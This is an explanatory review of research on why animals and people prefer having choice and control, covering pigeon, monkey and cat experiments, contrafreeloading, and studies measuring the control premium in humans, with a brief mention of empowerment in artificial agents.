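# Preference for Control and Choice in Animals and Humans, and Its Comparison with Empowerment in Artificial Agents

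## What do control, choice and empowerment mean?

People and many other animals prefer situations in which they can choose between options or affect what happens, even when choosing brings no extra reward. Psychologists call this a preference for choice or for control. In a standard example, rats in a maze with two paths to the same food tend to take the path that offers a choice of routes over the path with a single route. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) lists similar findings in pigeons, monkeys and people. Researchers disagree about whether animals and people value choosing itself or something that usually comes with it, such as information about the options or a change from routine. Researchers in artificial intelligence work with a related quantity, empowerment,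 which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own future.

### Options, control, belief and power

Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, built a framework to sort more than 100 of the field's terms. Much of the confusion about these terms comes from treating four different things as the same: having several options, having actions that make a difference, believing that one's actions make a difference, and having power over other people.

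Control is the degree to which an organism's actions change what happens next. A situation is controllable when the probability of an outcome depends on the action taken. A person can have a choice without having control. For example, imagine a machine with two buttons, each of which releases a token that is blue half the time and red half the time. The person has a free choice because two options are open. (If one button were covered, the choice would be forced.) But the person has no control over the colour, because the chance of blue is the same for both buttons. If the machine were rewired so that the left button always gave blue and the right button always gave red, the person would have full control over the colour, with the same number of options as before.

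Options with different outcomes do not give a person control either if they cannot choose freely between them. *Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) describes a gambling "room" where a computer alternates between two options that produce very different colours, so the player can predict the colours but cannot influence them.

Researchers have several ways of putting a number on control. The simplest is to take the probability of the desired outcome after one action and subtract its probability after another. If a light comes on 75% of the time when a person presses a button and 50% of the time when they do not, the difference is 25 percentage points. For actions with several possible outcomes, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

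D = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o) / M(o)]

Here P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o after each of the two actions, M(o) is their average, and the sums run over all outcomes. If the actions have identical effects, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and D is 0. In one of their experiments, a slot machine gave three colours with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gave them with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Each machine has one colour whose probability is twice the average, which contributes 0.7 × log₂2 = 0.7, and the shared colour contributes nothing, so D is 0.7 bits. D is 1 bit for the rewired two-button machine, where each button has its own colour, and 0 for the random one.

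Definitions of control start to conflict when a person does not know which action leads to which result. Suppose a child picks one of two closed hands, one of which hides a candy. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, count this as control because the result depends on which hand the child picks. If both hands held a candy, or neither did, the child would have no control. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, consider a contestant on the game show *Let's Make a Deal* who opens one of three doors without knowing whether it hides a car or a goat. They judge that the contestant chooses freely but probably feels little control.

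These two cases have the same structure. To someone who can see the candy, the result depends entirely on the child's choice, but to the child each hand has an even chance, so choosing one over the other doesn't improve the odds. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define control as the ability to produce desired results predictably, which means the child doesn't have it. This stricter sense is usually the relevant one in animal experiments, where the question is whether the animal can get the outcome it wants.

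Perceived control is the belief that one's actions affect outcomes, and it only loosely matches the control a person actually has. Cramer and colleagues told nearly 500 undergraduates that they would do a dull box-filling task for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which letter they picked. The students did not know which letter stood for which time. Among those who rated their control before picking, students choosing between an A and a B rated it at 26% on average, while students choosing between two identical As rated it at 3%. With three or more letters, the difference was no longer reliable. Students who saw four As could not affect the outcome, but they still rated their control at between 22% and 26%.

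Control over one's own life is different from power over other people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Spheres of Control Scale, Version I (Personal Efficacy and Interpersonal Control Subscales)*, a version of a questionnaire that the psychologist D. L. Paulhus introduced in 1983, has separate items for a person's sense of personal efficacy and their sense of control in dealings with others. A person may like to choose their own route to work without wanting to choose routes for other people. Most of the animal and laboratory evidence concerns control over one's own food, noise or money, and we can learn little from it about a wish to dominate others.

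### Testing whether choice has value of its own

Choice has intrinsic value for someone who values it beyond the rewards, information or variety it brings. To test for this, researchers offer free and forced choice side by side and keep everything else as similar as possible.

Tests of preference for choice need to match the rewards of free and forced options, which is easy to get wrong. If one of two free options gives more reward, a chooser can keep taking it, so matching the forced option to the average of the two would still favour free choice. Munuera and colleagues therefore set the forced option's reward equal to that of the better free option. Effort is less of a concern because it usually works against choosing. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) note in *Born to Choose* that animals and people prefer an option that leads to a further choice even though making that choice takes additional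 energy.

Free-choice and forced-choice conditions are harder to match on information and variety. In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) gave pigeons four lit keys in both conditions. Only green keys could bring food. The free-choice condition had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice condition had one green and three red. Both displays had four keys, two colours and one odd key out, so they matched in number, variety and information. The match is not perfect, since a stray peck is more likely to land on a green key in the free-choice condition.

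Mistry and Liljeholm encountered the variety problem in a study of people. Their participants chose between rooms with two slot machines each. The rooms had equal expected pay and equal uncertainty about the outcome of any one play, but the two machines differed in some rooms and were the same in others. Participants preferred the rooms where the machines differed. But those rooms also offered three colours of token instead of two, so a taste for variety could explain the result. In a second experiment, a computer alternated between the machines in some rooms. This removed the participants' control but kept the variety, so anyone who simply likes variety should still prefer the room with more colours.

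People also tend to rate an item more highly after picking it over a similar one, and this alone could make free choice look attractive. According to Munuera and colleagues, this revaluation seems to occur only when the options are close in value. One of their conditions therefore offered a free choice between an option that always paid and one that never did. Participants who have learned which option pays should not revalue it after choosing it, and they have nothing more to learn about either option.

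Experiments on unpleasant events need a further safeguard, because an animal that can switch off a shock will usually receive less of it, and any benefit might come from the smaller dose. In a yoked design, researchers pair two animals and give one a lever that ends the shock for both. The other has either no lever or one that does nothing. Both animals receive the same shocks at the same times and for the same duration, so a difference in their health or behaviour cannot be due to the amount of shock. Researchers often add a group that receives no shock, to see how close control brings an animal to normal. Englund and Cronin describe a comparison of this kind with noise. Monkeys that could stop the noise with a lever had similar levels of the stress hormone cortisol to monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without control had raised levels.

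Yoking can also use an animal's own earlier choices. In another experiment that Englund and Cronin review, monkeys preferred choosing the order of their tasks to having a computer set it, even when the computer repeated orders they had chosen before.

Even with yoking, only the animal that ends the noise knows when it will stop. The benefit may therefore come from prediction rather than control. Cramer and colleagues report that critics have raised the same objection to standard measures of control. Giving both animals a signal shortly before the noise stops would help separate the effects of prediction and control.

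### Terms from reinforcement learning and the brain

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, can learn from rewards what to do. A state is the situation the agent is in. An action is something it can do there, and a reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result is. Value is the reward the agent can expect from a state or action, including later rewards.

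An agent that knows what its actions do can work out their value by multiplying the probability of each outcome by that outcome's current worth and adding the results. Suppose a lever gives food with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3. If food is worth 2 and water 1, the lever is worth 1.7. If a large meal then reduces the worth of food to 0, the lever's value falls to 0.3 without any new learning.

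An agent can also learn values by trial and error, moving its old estimate part of the way towards each reward it receives:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. If an agent expects 5, receives 8 and has a learning rate of 0.1, its new estimate is 5.3. Giovanni and Liljeholm model gamblers with a rule of this form and add a bonus for control, so the value of a room is E + γFD, where E is the expected money, F is 1 if the player chooses freely and 0 if the computer chooses, and D is the divergence between the options. They fit γ to each person's behaviour, and it measures how much that person cares about control. The bonus is zero if the computer chooses or if the options do not diverge.

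Trial-and-error learning can also produce a preference for choice by accident. Munuera and colleagues point to Q-learning, a common algorithm that calculates the value of a situation from the best action available in it. When its estimates of each action's value are noisy, the action that looks best is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. This error is more likely with two options than with one, so the algorithm overrates free choice even without any bonus for it.

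The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps to link actions with rewards. Midbrain neurons release the chemical messenger dopamine there, and the release rises briefly when a reward is better than expected, much like the prediction error in the learning rule. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports planning and helps to regulate emotion, including reactions to threat. Leotti and colleagues take stronger striatal activity in brain scans during free choice as a hint that choosing is rewarding, but they also note that activity in part of the striatum rises in response to any highly noticeable stimulus. The stronger activity could therefore partly reflect attention.

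### From effectance to a need for control

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained behaviour by outside rewards and bodily needs. Clark Hull, an influential theorist of the 1940s, held that the basic needs were food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, describe findings that were hard to explain this way. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a new part of a maze, and monkeys solved problems just for the chance to look around.

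In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed that animals and people also have a motive to produce effects on their surroundings, which he called effectance. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) point out two details in White's account that later work often omits. The effect need not be intended, so a baby who knocks over a cup by accident can still enjoy having done it. The motive also depends on novelty and subsides once a situation offers no new possibilities. A person driven by effectance alone would therefore tire of a machine they had fully mastered, while a person who needs control should continue to value it.

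In 1968, Richard deCharms moved the emphasis from producing effects to being the origin of one's own actions. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan then developed self-determination theory, which names three psychological needs: competence, relatedness (a sense of belonging) and autonomy (Deci and Ryan, 2000). White's effectance became part of competence. According to Deterding and colleagues, the common questionnaires on competence mostly measure how well people think they perform a task, rather than whether they notice that their actions have effects. High scores are therefore weak evidence for effectance. Julian Rotter and Albert Bandura studied people's beliefs about whether their actions could bring results.

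Leotti and colleagues drew on all of these traditions to make a much stronger claim, that the desire for control is innate, that evolution selected for it, and that it is a "biological imperative for survival". In their account, animals and people exercise control by choosing, and every choice, however small, strengthens their sense of control. As evidence, they cite the preference for free choice in several species, the harm that uncontrollable stress does, and the involvement of the striatum and prefrontal cortex. They also cite four-month-old infants who became upset when a reward stopped depending on their own movements, even though the reward kept coming.

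The evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others. A reaction at four months comes too early to reflect cultural ideas about freedom, but by then the child has had four months to learn that acting brings results. Physical restraint reliably stresses rodents, but it takes away movement as well as control. Some of the benefits in the review come from perceived control where no real control existed, so they show the value of believing that one has control. The review also calls control imperative for survival, but where it compares control with eating, it says only that control may be critical for an individual to thrive.

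Mistry and Liljeholm give a narrower evolutionary reason for liking control. An animal's needs change from hour to hour, and an animal with one action that brings food and another that brings water can get whichever it needs at the time. A liking for control could have evolved because control was useful in this way, and the animal might now value control for its own sake. This account gives no reason to value a choice between buttons that do the same thing, but on the account of Leotti and colleagues, even that choice should have some appeal as long as the chooser believes it matters.

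Leotti and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always want to decide. They cite a healthcare study of 823 people in which 95.6% said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same of making them. They argue that a person who leaves a decision to a doctor or a friend still exercises control by choosing not to decide. This may be true of some patients, but if every refusal to choose counts as a choice, no refusal can be evidence against a need for control.

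## Do animals prefer to have a choice when the reward is the same?

Rats and pigeons have not grown up hearing that freedom is good, so animal experiments avoid one difficulty with the human evidence. In 1970, the psychologists Voss and Homzie ran the maze experiment in which rats tended to take the path with a choice of routes. Later researchers adopted its two-stage design, in which an animal first picks a situation and then acts within it. But Munuera and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether the rats valued choice itself. A branching path also gives a rat more to explore and lets it vary its route between runs.

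### The concurrent-chain procedure

Researchers who study birds use a version of the two-stage design known as the concurrent-chain procedure. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, tested pigeons this way in a box with two lower keys and four upper keys. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, later repeated the experiment with hens. It ran as follows:

1. The two lower keys light up white. Each has its own timer, which runs for an unpredictable period that averages 30 seconds.
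2. Once a key's timer has run out, the next peck on that key turns off both white keys and starts the second stage for that side.
3. On one side, two coloured keys light up and the bird can earn food on either (free choice). On the other side, only one key lights up (forced choice). On both sides, food comes with the first peck after 20 seconds.
4. The bird eats for a few seconds, and the white keys light up again.

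The share of pecks the bird gives each white key measures its preference. Because the timers are unpredictable, the bird benefits from continuing to try both keys, so it regularly experiences both second stages. If two thirds of its pecks go to the left key, it has a two-to-one preference for whatever the left key leads to.

The procedure measures preference before the bird reaches the second-stage keys because pecks on those keys would be a poor measure, as Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) explain in *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen*. If one key rewards fast pecking and another rewards slow pecking, a bird will peck the first key more often whether or not it prefers that key.

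Many birds favour one side, so researchers switch which side offers free choice. Suppose a pigeon makes 60% of its pecks on the left when free choice is on the left, and 52% on the left when free choice is on the right. It favours the left in both cases, but the shift of 8 percentage points shows a preference for free choice.

### What do pigeons prefer?

Catania's pigeons preferred two working keys to one. When only one of two keys could bring food, they also preferred a pair whose different colours showed which key worked to a pair in the same colour. They preferred the different colours for this information, since they did not favour them when both keys could bring food.

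A fair test therefore had to hold information constant, and the displays of green and red keys that Catania and Sagvolden used in 1980 did so. Each had three keys of one colour and one of the other, so the colour of a key picked at random carries the same information in both:

−(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.81 bits

The pigeons consistently preferred the free-choice display, which had three working green keys, over the other display, which had one. The number of lit keys, their variety and the information they provided cannot explain this preference.

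Pigeons might prefer two working keys to one because two give them a larger area to peck. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, varied the size and number of keys separately. Pigeons usually preferred one medium key to two small ones, so size could outweigh choice. But they were mostly indifferent between one medium key and one large key, and reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key, which area alone cannot explain.

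The bird's tastes may also change from moment to moment. With two keys it can take whichever it prefers at the time, so free choice would be useful rather than valuable in itself. Catania, de Souza and Ono tested this by adding an option that the birds would rarely take. They compare it to a diner who nearly always orders seafood but still prefers a restaurant that also serves meat.

In one experiment, birds chose between a free-choice side with a green and a yellow key and a forced-choice side with a green and a red key. Green delivered food after 20 seconds, yellow after 40 seconds and red never. After choosing a side, the birds could peck its keys until the first food delivery, so they pecked green almost exclusively on both sides and got all their food from it. They still tended to prefer the free-choice side. Their preference moved in the expected direction in 10 of 12 changes of condition,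 which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent.

The yellow key had brought food in training and the red key had not, so the birds might have been drawn to yellow or put off by red. The researchers compared green alone with green and red, and found no sign that the birds avoided red. They argue against an attraction to yellow by citing earlier findings that the preference does not reliably grow with the number of working keys, as it should if each key added its own appeal.

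The effect was small. The researchers compare a typical result to the preference a bird would show for 52.5 food deliveries an hour over 47.5. They suggest that even a weak preference could matter when other rewards are weak, for instance when an animal has eaten enough. The sample was also small, with only five pigeons, two of which gave unstable results. The researchers left out two more birds, one because of equipment problems and one because it strongly favoured the left key. They defend this by comparing their birds to biological preparations, which scientists discard when they fail. But dropping birds after seeing how they behave makes it harder to know how common the preference is.

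### Novelty and favourite keys

Pigeons also prefer whichever kind of choice they have not had recently. In *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, Ono (2004) gave some birds only forced choices for a time and others only free choices, then offered both. The birds used to free choice quickly shifted towards forced choice, and the others towards free choice. Ono concluded that recent experience mattered more than whether a choice was free. In a short experiment, a preference for change could therefore look like a preference for choice, or hide a real one.

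A more serious problem is that a preference for one location can look like a preference for choice. A pigeon that likes to peck the left key can always do so when both keys work, but not when the only working key is sometimes on the right. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tested this with 11 pigeons, which received food half the time whatever they did in the second stage. Three preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not to have a choice. Two of the three that preferred choice also strongly favoured one location.

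Goldsmith's hens had similar habits when given two keys. Two of the six favoured the right one whatever its colour, and another favoured particular colours. In some of the forced-choice conditions, the working key changed position at random, so a hen's favourite was often missing. The hens at first seemed to confirm Catania's result, with 38 of 42 shifts in the expected direction, but the preference was weaker after Goldsmith changed the timers to make them enter both second stages equally often.

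A preference for certain key locations does not explain all the evidence. Catania and Sagvolden also ran conditions in which the odd-coloured key stayed in one place, sometimes where a bird had pecked a lot. At that spot, the key worked in the forced-choice display but not in the free-choice display. A bird that only wanted its favourite spot should have preferred forced choice, but the pigeons still preferred free choice. With so few birds in each experiment, we can conclude at most that some pigeons weakly prefer choice, and that a habit or a recent change can easily outweigh this preference.

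### Do monkeys want to choose their own tasks?

Suzuki (1999) used a similar procedure with long-tailed macaques and varied each option's probability of reward. The monkeys preferred free choice to the side that offered only the better option, and their preference grew with the number of good options in the free choice. Pigeons' preference, by contrast, does not reliably increase with the number of keys. Having more good options also makes a poor pick less likely, so the increase in the monkeys' preference may reflect the reward as well as the choice.

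Englund and Cronin review a better-controlled experiment on task order, in which six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys used joysticks to play simple computer games for food pellets. A monkey first moved a cursor to one of two icons. The choice icon opened a menu of four games, which the monkey could play in any order. The other icon brought up the same four games one at a time, in an order set by the computer. Either way, the monkey had to finish all four games and could earn the same number of pellets.

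In the first experiment, the computer used the order that the monkey had most recently chosen. The monkeys got a preferred order whichever icon they picked, so only the act of choosing should have differed. They showed no clear preference, with capuchins picking the choice icon 53.5% of the time and rhesus monkeys 51.9%. No individual differed reliably from chance. Five of the monkeys then worked with a single pair of icons for about 500 rounds and still showed no preference.

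The researchers next made the computer's order random. With 50 rounds per pair of icons, the monkeys still showed no reliable preference, but with 500 rounds about half of them came to favour the choice icon. They were then given two more pairs of icons for 500 rounds each, and by the last pair all 11 monkeys preferred to choose.

That result does not show that choosing has intrinsic value, because a monkey that sets the order can put its favourite games first, and if those are the quickest, the pellets come sooner. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that with the third pair of icons the preference appeared almost at once, before the monkeys had much time to learn about small differences in timing. The monkeys may have learned to prefer menus in general, but that preference would still depend on the better order that menus had brought them in the past.

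In the final experiment, the computer again repeated orders the monkeys had chosen earlier. With the first pair of icons, one monkey of 11 preferred to choose. With the second pair, two of the five rhesus monkeys and two of the five remaining capuchins did, and with the third pair, four rhesus monkeys and no capuchins did. In total, monkeys reliably preferred to choose in 9 of 31 tests, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and no monkey ever preferred the computer's order. Some of the monkeys, mostly rhesus, seemed to want to choose.

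Englund and Cronin's summary of this experiment overstates the results by omitting that no monkey at first preferred choosing to receiving its own earlier order, and that only some did later. By the end, the monkeys had spent about 1,500 rounds learning that a menu led to a better order than the alternative, so the later preference may have been a habit carried over from earlier experiments. However, such a habit should fade once it stops being useful, and among the rhesus monkeys the preference instead spread from one animal to four.

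The choice icon also led to four game icons at once, while the other led to one at a time, so the experiment matched the order, the effort and the food but not the number or variety of icons on the screen. Catania and Sagvolden matched number and variety but did not give each bird a copy of its own earlier choices, so each design leaves open an explanation that the other addresses.

Englund and Cronin also describe capuchins that chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same average reward. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey picked it. The capuchins occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which restored it to full size. This is consistent with a preference for having options, but the monkeys may also have wanted variety or simply reacted to an object that was about to vanish.

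### When do animals avoid a choice?

In *Escape from Freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) found pigeons that paid attention to a choice only to avoid it, which they should never do if animals valued every extra option. One side of the apparatus led to a green key that gave four seconds of access to food after a delay. The other side offered the same green key and a red key that gave food immediately, but for a shorter time.

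When the red key gave up to two seconds of food, the pigeons strongly preferred the side with both keys and always took red. The researchers then cut the red key's food to a quarter of a second. The birds began to choose green on both sides, but now strongly preferred the side without the red key.

Hayes and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The difference in the food the birds actually received was not enough to explain the preference. The birds did not avoid the red key when it appeared outside a choice, and they had no general dislike of displays with several keys. When the researchers moved the forced choice to the other side, a bird switched to that side.

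In this experiment and in the one with the yellow key, pigeons had a second option that they rarely used. The yellow key made free choice more attractive and the red key made it less attractive, probably because only the red key was tempting. The yellow key delivered food later than the green one, so a bird lost nothing by ignoring it. The red key offered food at once, and a bird had to pass it up to get the larger meal. Choosing the side without the red key let the bird avoid having to resist it.

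Effort can also outweigh choice. In a 1984 experiment, three pigeons could earn food by pecking one key several times or by pecking that many different keys once each, in any order. With nine keys, the second option gave them far more freedom, but they preferred the single key until it required three to five times as many pecks. Moving between keys is extra work, so the birds may have liked having a choice, but not enough to make up for that work.

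### Working for food that is free

Some animals press a lever for food while the same food sits in an open dish nearby. This behaviour, called contrafreeloading, is often taken as a sign that animals like to control what they get. Carder and Berkowitz (1970), in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food*, found that rats preferred earned food as long as the work was not too demanding. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, list similar findings in chimpanzees, macaques, pigs, giraffes, grizzly bears, maned wolves, chickens and people.

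How common the behaviour appears depends on the definition. A strict definition requires an animal to earn at least half of its food. Other researchers count any work for food while free food remains, because an animal that only wanted to save energy would do none.

Cats are the best-known exception. In an early laboratory study, six cats ate the free food first, but the researchers had kept them hungry, which tends to reduce contrafreeloading in other species. Delgado and colleagues later tested 17 normally fed pet cats at home. Each cat had ten half-hour sessions with a plastic food puzzle and a tray of the same size, both holding the same amount of food. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Eight ate almost entirely from the tray, five ate a little from the puzzle, and four took close to half of their food from it. Three other cats left the study after refusing to use the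 puzzle in training, so the result probably overstates how willing cats are to work.

Results from recent studies of birds are also mixed. In 2025, researchers offered 12 budgerigars an open container of food, one with the food under wood shavings, and one with shavings and a plastic cover that the birds had to pierce. When the birds were not hungry, they went to the harder of two containers first in 31 of 56 trials, no different from chance. Half of the birds spent most of their time at the harder containers. But in trials with the plastic-covered container, untrained birds that spent time there failed to reach the food in 27 of 37 cases, so time at a container does not show that a bird earned food from it. In a 2018 experiment, pigeons preferred the food that was easier to get.

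One explanation for contrafreeloading is that animals work for food to gather information. Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997) argue in *Free food or earned food?* that a poor source of food in the wild may later become the best one, so it is useful to keep checking it. This explains why hungry animals work less: they need the food now more than they need to learn about the future. The budgerigars fit this pattern. When open food was available, they spent less time at the plastic-covered container if they had been deprived of food. Domestic laying hens also work less for their food than jungle fowl, their wild ancestors, possibly because the food supply on a farm is stable and the hens have less to learn about it.

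It is less clear what an animal could learn when it can already see the food. The budgerigars' containers were transparent and the cats' puzzle had a translucent cover, so these animals could see the food inside, although they could still learn how hard it was to reach. Japanese macaques also worked to start films while other films played for free, so the behaviour is not limited to learning about food.

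Researchers who had tested Grey parrots proposed another explanation, that birds work for food they could get free when they treat the task as a game. If so, kea, a more playful parrot from New Zealand, should do it more often than Greys. When eight kea could take the same food from a lidded cup or an open one, they chose the lidded cup in 39% to 50% of trials. Three of the four Greys had done so in 26% to 36%, and the fourth in 87%. But every kea preferred walnuts without shells, while two of five Greys preferred to crack them. General playfulness therefore does not predict the behaviour well, although a bird may still enjoy one task and not another. When both cups were empty, all eight kea still opened the lidded one at least half the time, so having to open a lid did not put them off.

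An animal that likes control should prefer food it earns by its own actions to free food. But earning food also gives the animal something to do and something to learn, so a preference for earned food doesn't show which motive is responsible. A yoked comparison could separate control from activity by giving the animal two levers, one that delivers food and one that does nothing while food arrives at the times the animal had earned it on an earlier day. An animal that only wanted activity should press both levers equally, while one that likes control should prefer the lever that works. Long experience with both levers, and a signal before each delivery, would leave the animal little to learn from pressing.

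## How much will people give up to choose for themselves?

People can work for money and report what they believe, so researchers can measure how much they value choice more precisely than in pigeons. Researchers offer a person either a choice with a lower expected reward or no choice with a higher one, and look for the difference in expected reward at which the person likes both options equally.

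### Free and forced choice on a screen

Munuera and colleagues, in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, adapted the two-stage design for a computer. On each trial, 58 people first picked one of two coloured squares. One square let them choose between two abstract images, and the other led to an image the computer picked. When an image paid off, a large green euro sign appeared. Everyone first practised free and forced trials equally often, so they could learn how often each image paid.

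People took the free option, which let them choose between two images, in 64% of test trials, even though the better of the two gave a reward no more often than the forced image. The odds of a reward made little difference. People took the free option in 65% of trials when every image gave a reward half the time, and in 66% when the forced image and one free image always gave a reward and the other free image never did. In that last condition, choosing could only lower their chance of a reward. They earned one in 98.9% of free trials, against 100% of forced ones, because they occasionally picked the wrong image.

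The preference appeared at the start of the test and did not fade, even when rewards were certain. This makes curiosity and the revaluation of chosen items unlikely explanations.

To measure how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves, the researchers tested another 36 people and rewarded the forced option more often. The better free image always gave a reward 75% of the time. When the forced image did too, people picked the free option in 68% of trials. This fell to 49% when the forced image gave a reward 85% of the time and to 39% when it did so 95% of the time. The researchers estimate that people were indifferent when the forced image gave a reward 88% of the time, or about 17% more often than the better free image. The raw figures suggest that people would give up slightly less, because they were already about evenly split at 85%. Misjudged odds do not explain the preference,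 since people's estimates were about equally accurate for free and forced images.

However, people gave up euro signs rather than actual euros. Everyone received 40 euros and believed that 10 of these depended on doing all the trials correctly, but no single reward had a fixed cash value. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that paying people for each reward could weaken the preference, and that large enough payments might remove it. People also differed in ways the averages don't show. According to the researchers' model, 28% of the first group took into account the worst result a free choice could bring, and chose freely less often as that risk grew.

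The same 36 people did another experiment in which all the images paid equally often. In the forced option, the computer now picked one of two images at random, so it offered as much variety as the free option. People still chose the free option in 69% of trials, so a taste for variety is unlikely to explain their preference.

The researchers then made people's actions less reliable by sometimes swapping the image a person had picked for the other one. The preference for free choice fell by 2.4 percentage points when 15% of trials had swaps and by 5.4 points when 30% did, drops that could easily be chance. Yet swapping 30% of picks reduced people's control over which image appeared from 1 bit to about 0.12 bits, by the Jensen-Shannon measure. If the preference were proportional to this kind of control, it would have almost disappeared.

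The swaps did affect people's next choices. As swaps became more common, people who had just made a forced choice were less likely to return to free choice, while those who had just chosen freely kept doing so. After a trial without a swap, people were more likely to repeat their pick if it had been rewarded. After a swap, they tended to repeat it whether or not it had been rewarded. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control, but people may also have ignored results they had not caused.

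### Paying with real money

Economists use the term "control premium" for the expected reward a person gives up to decide for themselves. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured it by asking people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. If everyone had taken the bet they thought more likely to win, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average person gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

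An earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describes the procedure. Students looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later get it right. They then made ten choices between a question of their own and one of their partner's, and a correct answer to the chosen question paid $20. While choosing, they saw only their earlier estimates. This separates a preference for control from overconfidence, because the estimates already reflect any overconfidence.

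The working paper's figures suggest a smaller effect. Students who gave estimates bet on themselves in 59.9% of decisions, compared with the 56.3% predicted from those estimates. The 64.9% figure comes from 22 other students, who chose between the questions directly without giving estimates. If the published percentages come from the same data, they compare one group's choices with another group's beliefs. The researchers argue that the smaller gap is an underestimate, because people hesitate to take a bet when the estimates they gave are on the screen and show it to be worse.

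Only a minority of students paid the premium. The lower estimate of its size, 8%, assumes that students who never took a worse bet paid nothing. On that assumption, 18 of the 69 students with consistent choices paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. When the estimated chances of winning the two bets differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet.

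Betting on one's own answer is not quite the same as making a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, put a price on the right to decide, using a game about a risky project. A "principal" starts with the right to run the project and can hand it over to an "agent". Whoever runs it picks one of two versions and pays for effort, and each unit of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The measurement has three steps:

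1. The principal states how much effort she would put in herself, and the lowest effort from the agent for which she would hand over the project. At that lowest effort, she should be equally happy to keep the right or give it up.
2. The researchers turn these two outcomes into lotteries. Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself and would hand over the project for an effort of 60. In one version of the game, keeping the right gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points. Handing it over gives her a 60% chance of 190 points and a 40% chance of 100.
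3. Later, with no mention of the game, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. Suppose she asks for 120 points for the lottery she gets by keeping the right, and 140 for the one she gets by handing it over. Since she was equally happy with both in the game, the right to decide must have been worth 20 points to her.

This method accounts for the principal's attitude to risk and does not depend on how much effort she expects from the agent. On average, the 69 principals valued the lotteries from handing over the project 16.7% more than those from keeping it, and 83% placed a positive value on deciding. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value of deciding. Since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled the results, the principals did not simply believe they were luckier than other people.

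The game is complicated, though, and the result depends on principals stating their true point of indifference. A principal who treats the minimum effort as a demand, and asks for more than she would accept, will seem to value control. Bartling and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing principals both outcomes side by side and letting them change their answers. They also compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the principals' stated values, and found a gap of 7.1%.

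In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used a simpler task and tested losses as well as gains. They analysed data from 50 people who had to pick the better of two shapes. The results were random, so everyone was right half the time. People could then pay a computer program to pick for them, after seeing its success rate and its fee. Using the program would have left them better off in half of the trials, but they used it in only 29%, for gains and losses alike. When the program was the better option, they still chose for themselves 47% to 48% of the time. When choosing for themselves was better, they used the program only about 5% of the time.

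People rated their own accuracy at 57% on average, so overconfidence explains part of this. After allowing for it, the researchers estimated the control premium at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses, with £10 at stake in each trial. The premium is the point at which a person would be indifferent, whereas the actual cost was about £0.70 per trial. The instructions also told people to look for any rules that made some shapes better, so some may have kept choosing in the hope of finding one.

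Participants judged fairly accurately how often they had made the right decision about using the program, and the researchers conclude from this that people knew they were giving something up for control. But someone can know they were wrong about a quarter of the time without knowing which decisions were wrong or that most of their mistakes went in the same direction.

In *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) used a much larger sample and a more direct method. They asked 1,395 people online to make ten choices between lotteries, and used the answers to find two lotteries that each person liked equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to choose between the two instead of letting someone else choose. Since the lotteries were equally appealing, choosing could not bring a better result. Even so, 54.4% would pay to choose, 18.8% would pay nothing,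 and 26.5% preferred to let the other person choose. The average payment was 4% to 5% of the value of the decision. Errors in matching the lotteries could explain less than 1% among people who had chosen fairly consistently. The 4% to 5% figure is probably the best estimate of the intrinsic value of choice, and it is much lower than the 16.7% from the project game.

### Why did a large German survey find the opposite?

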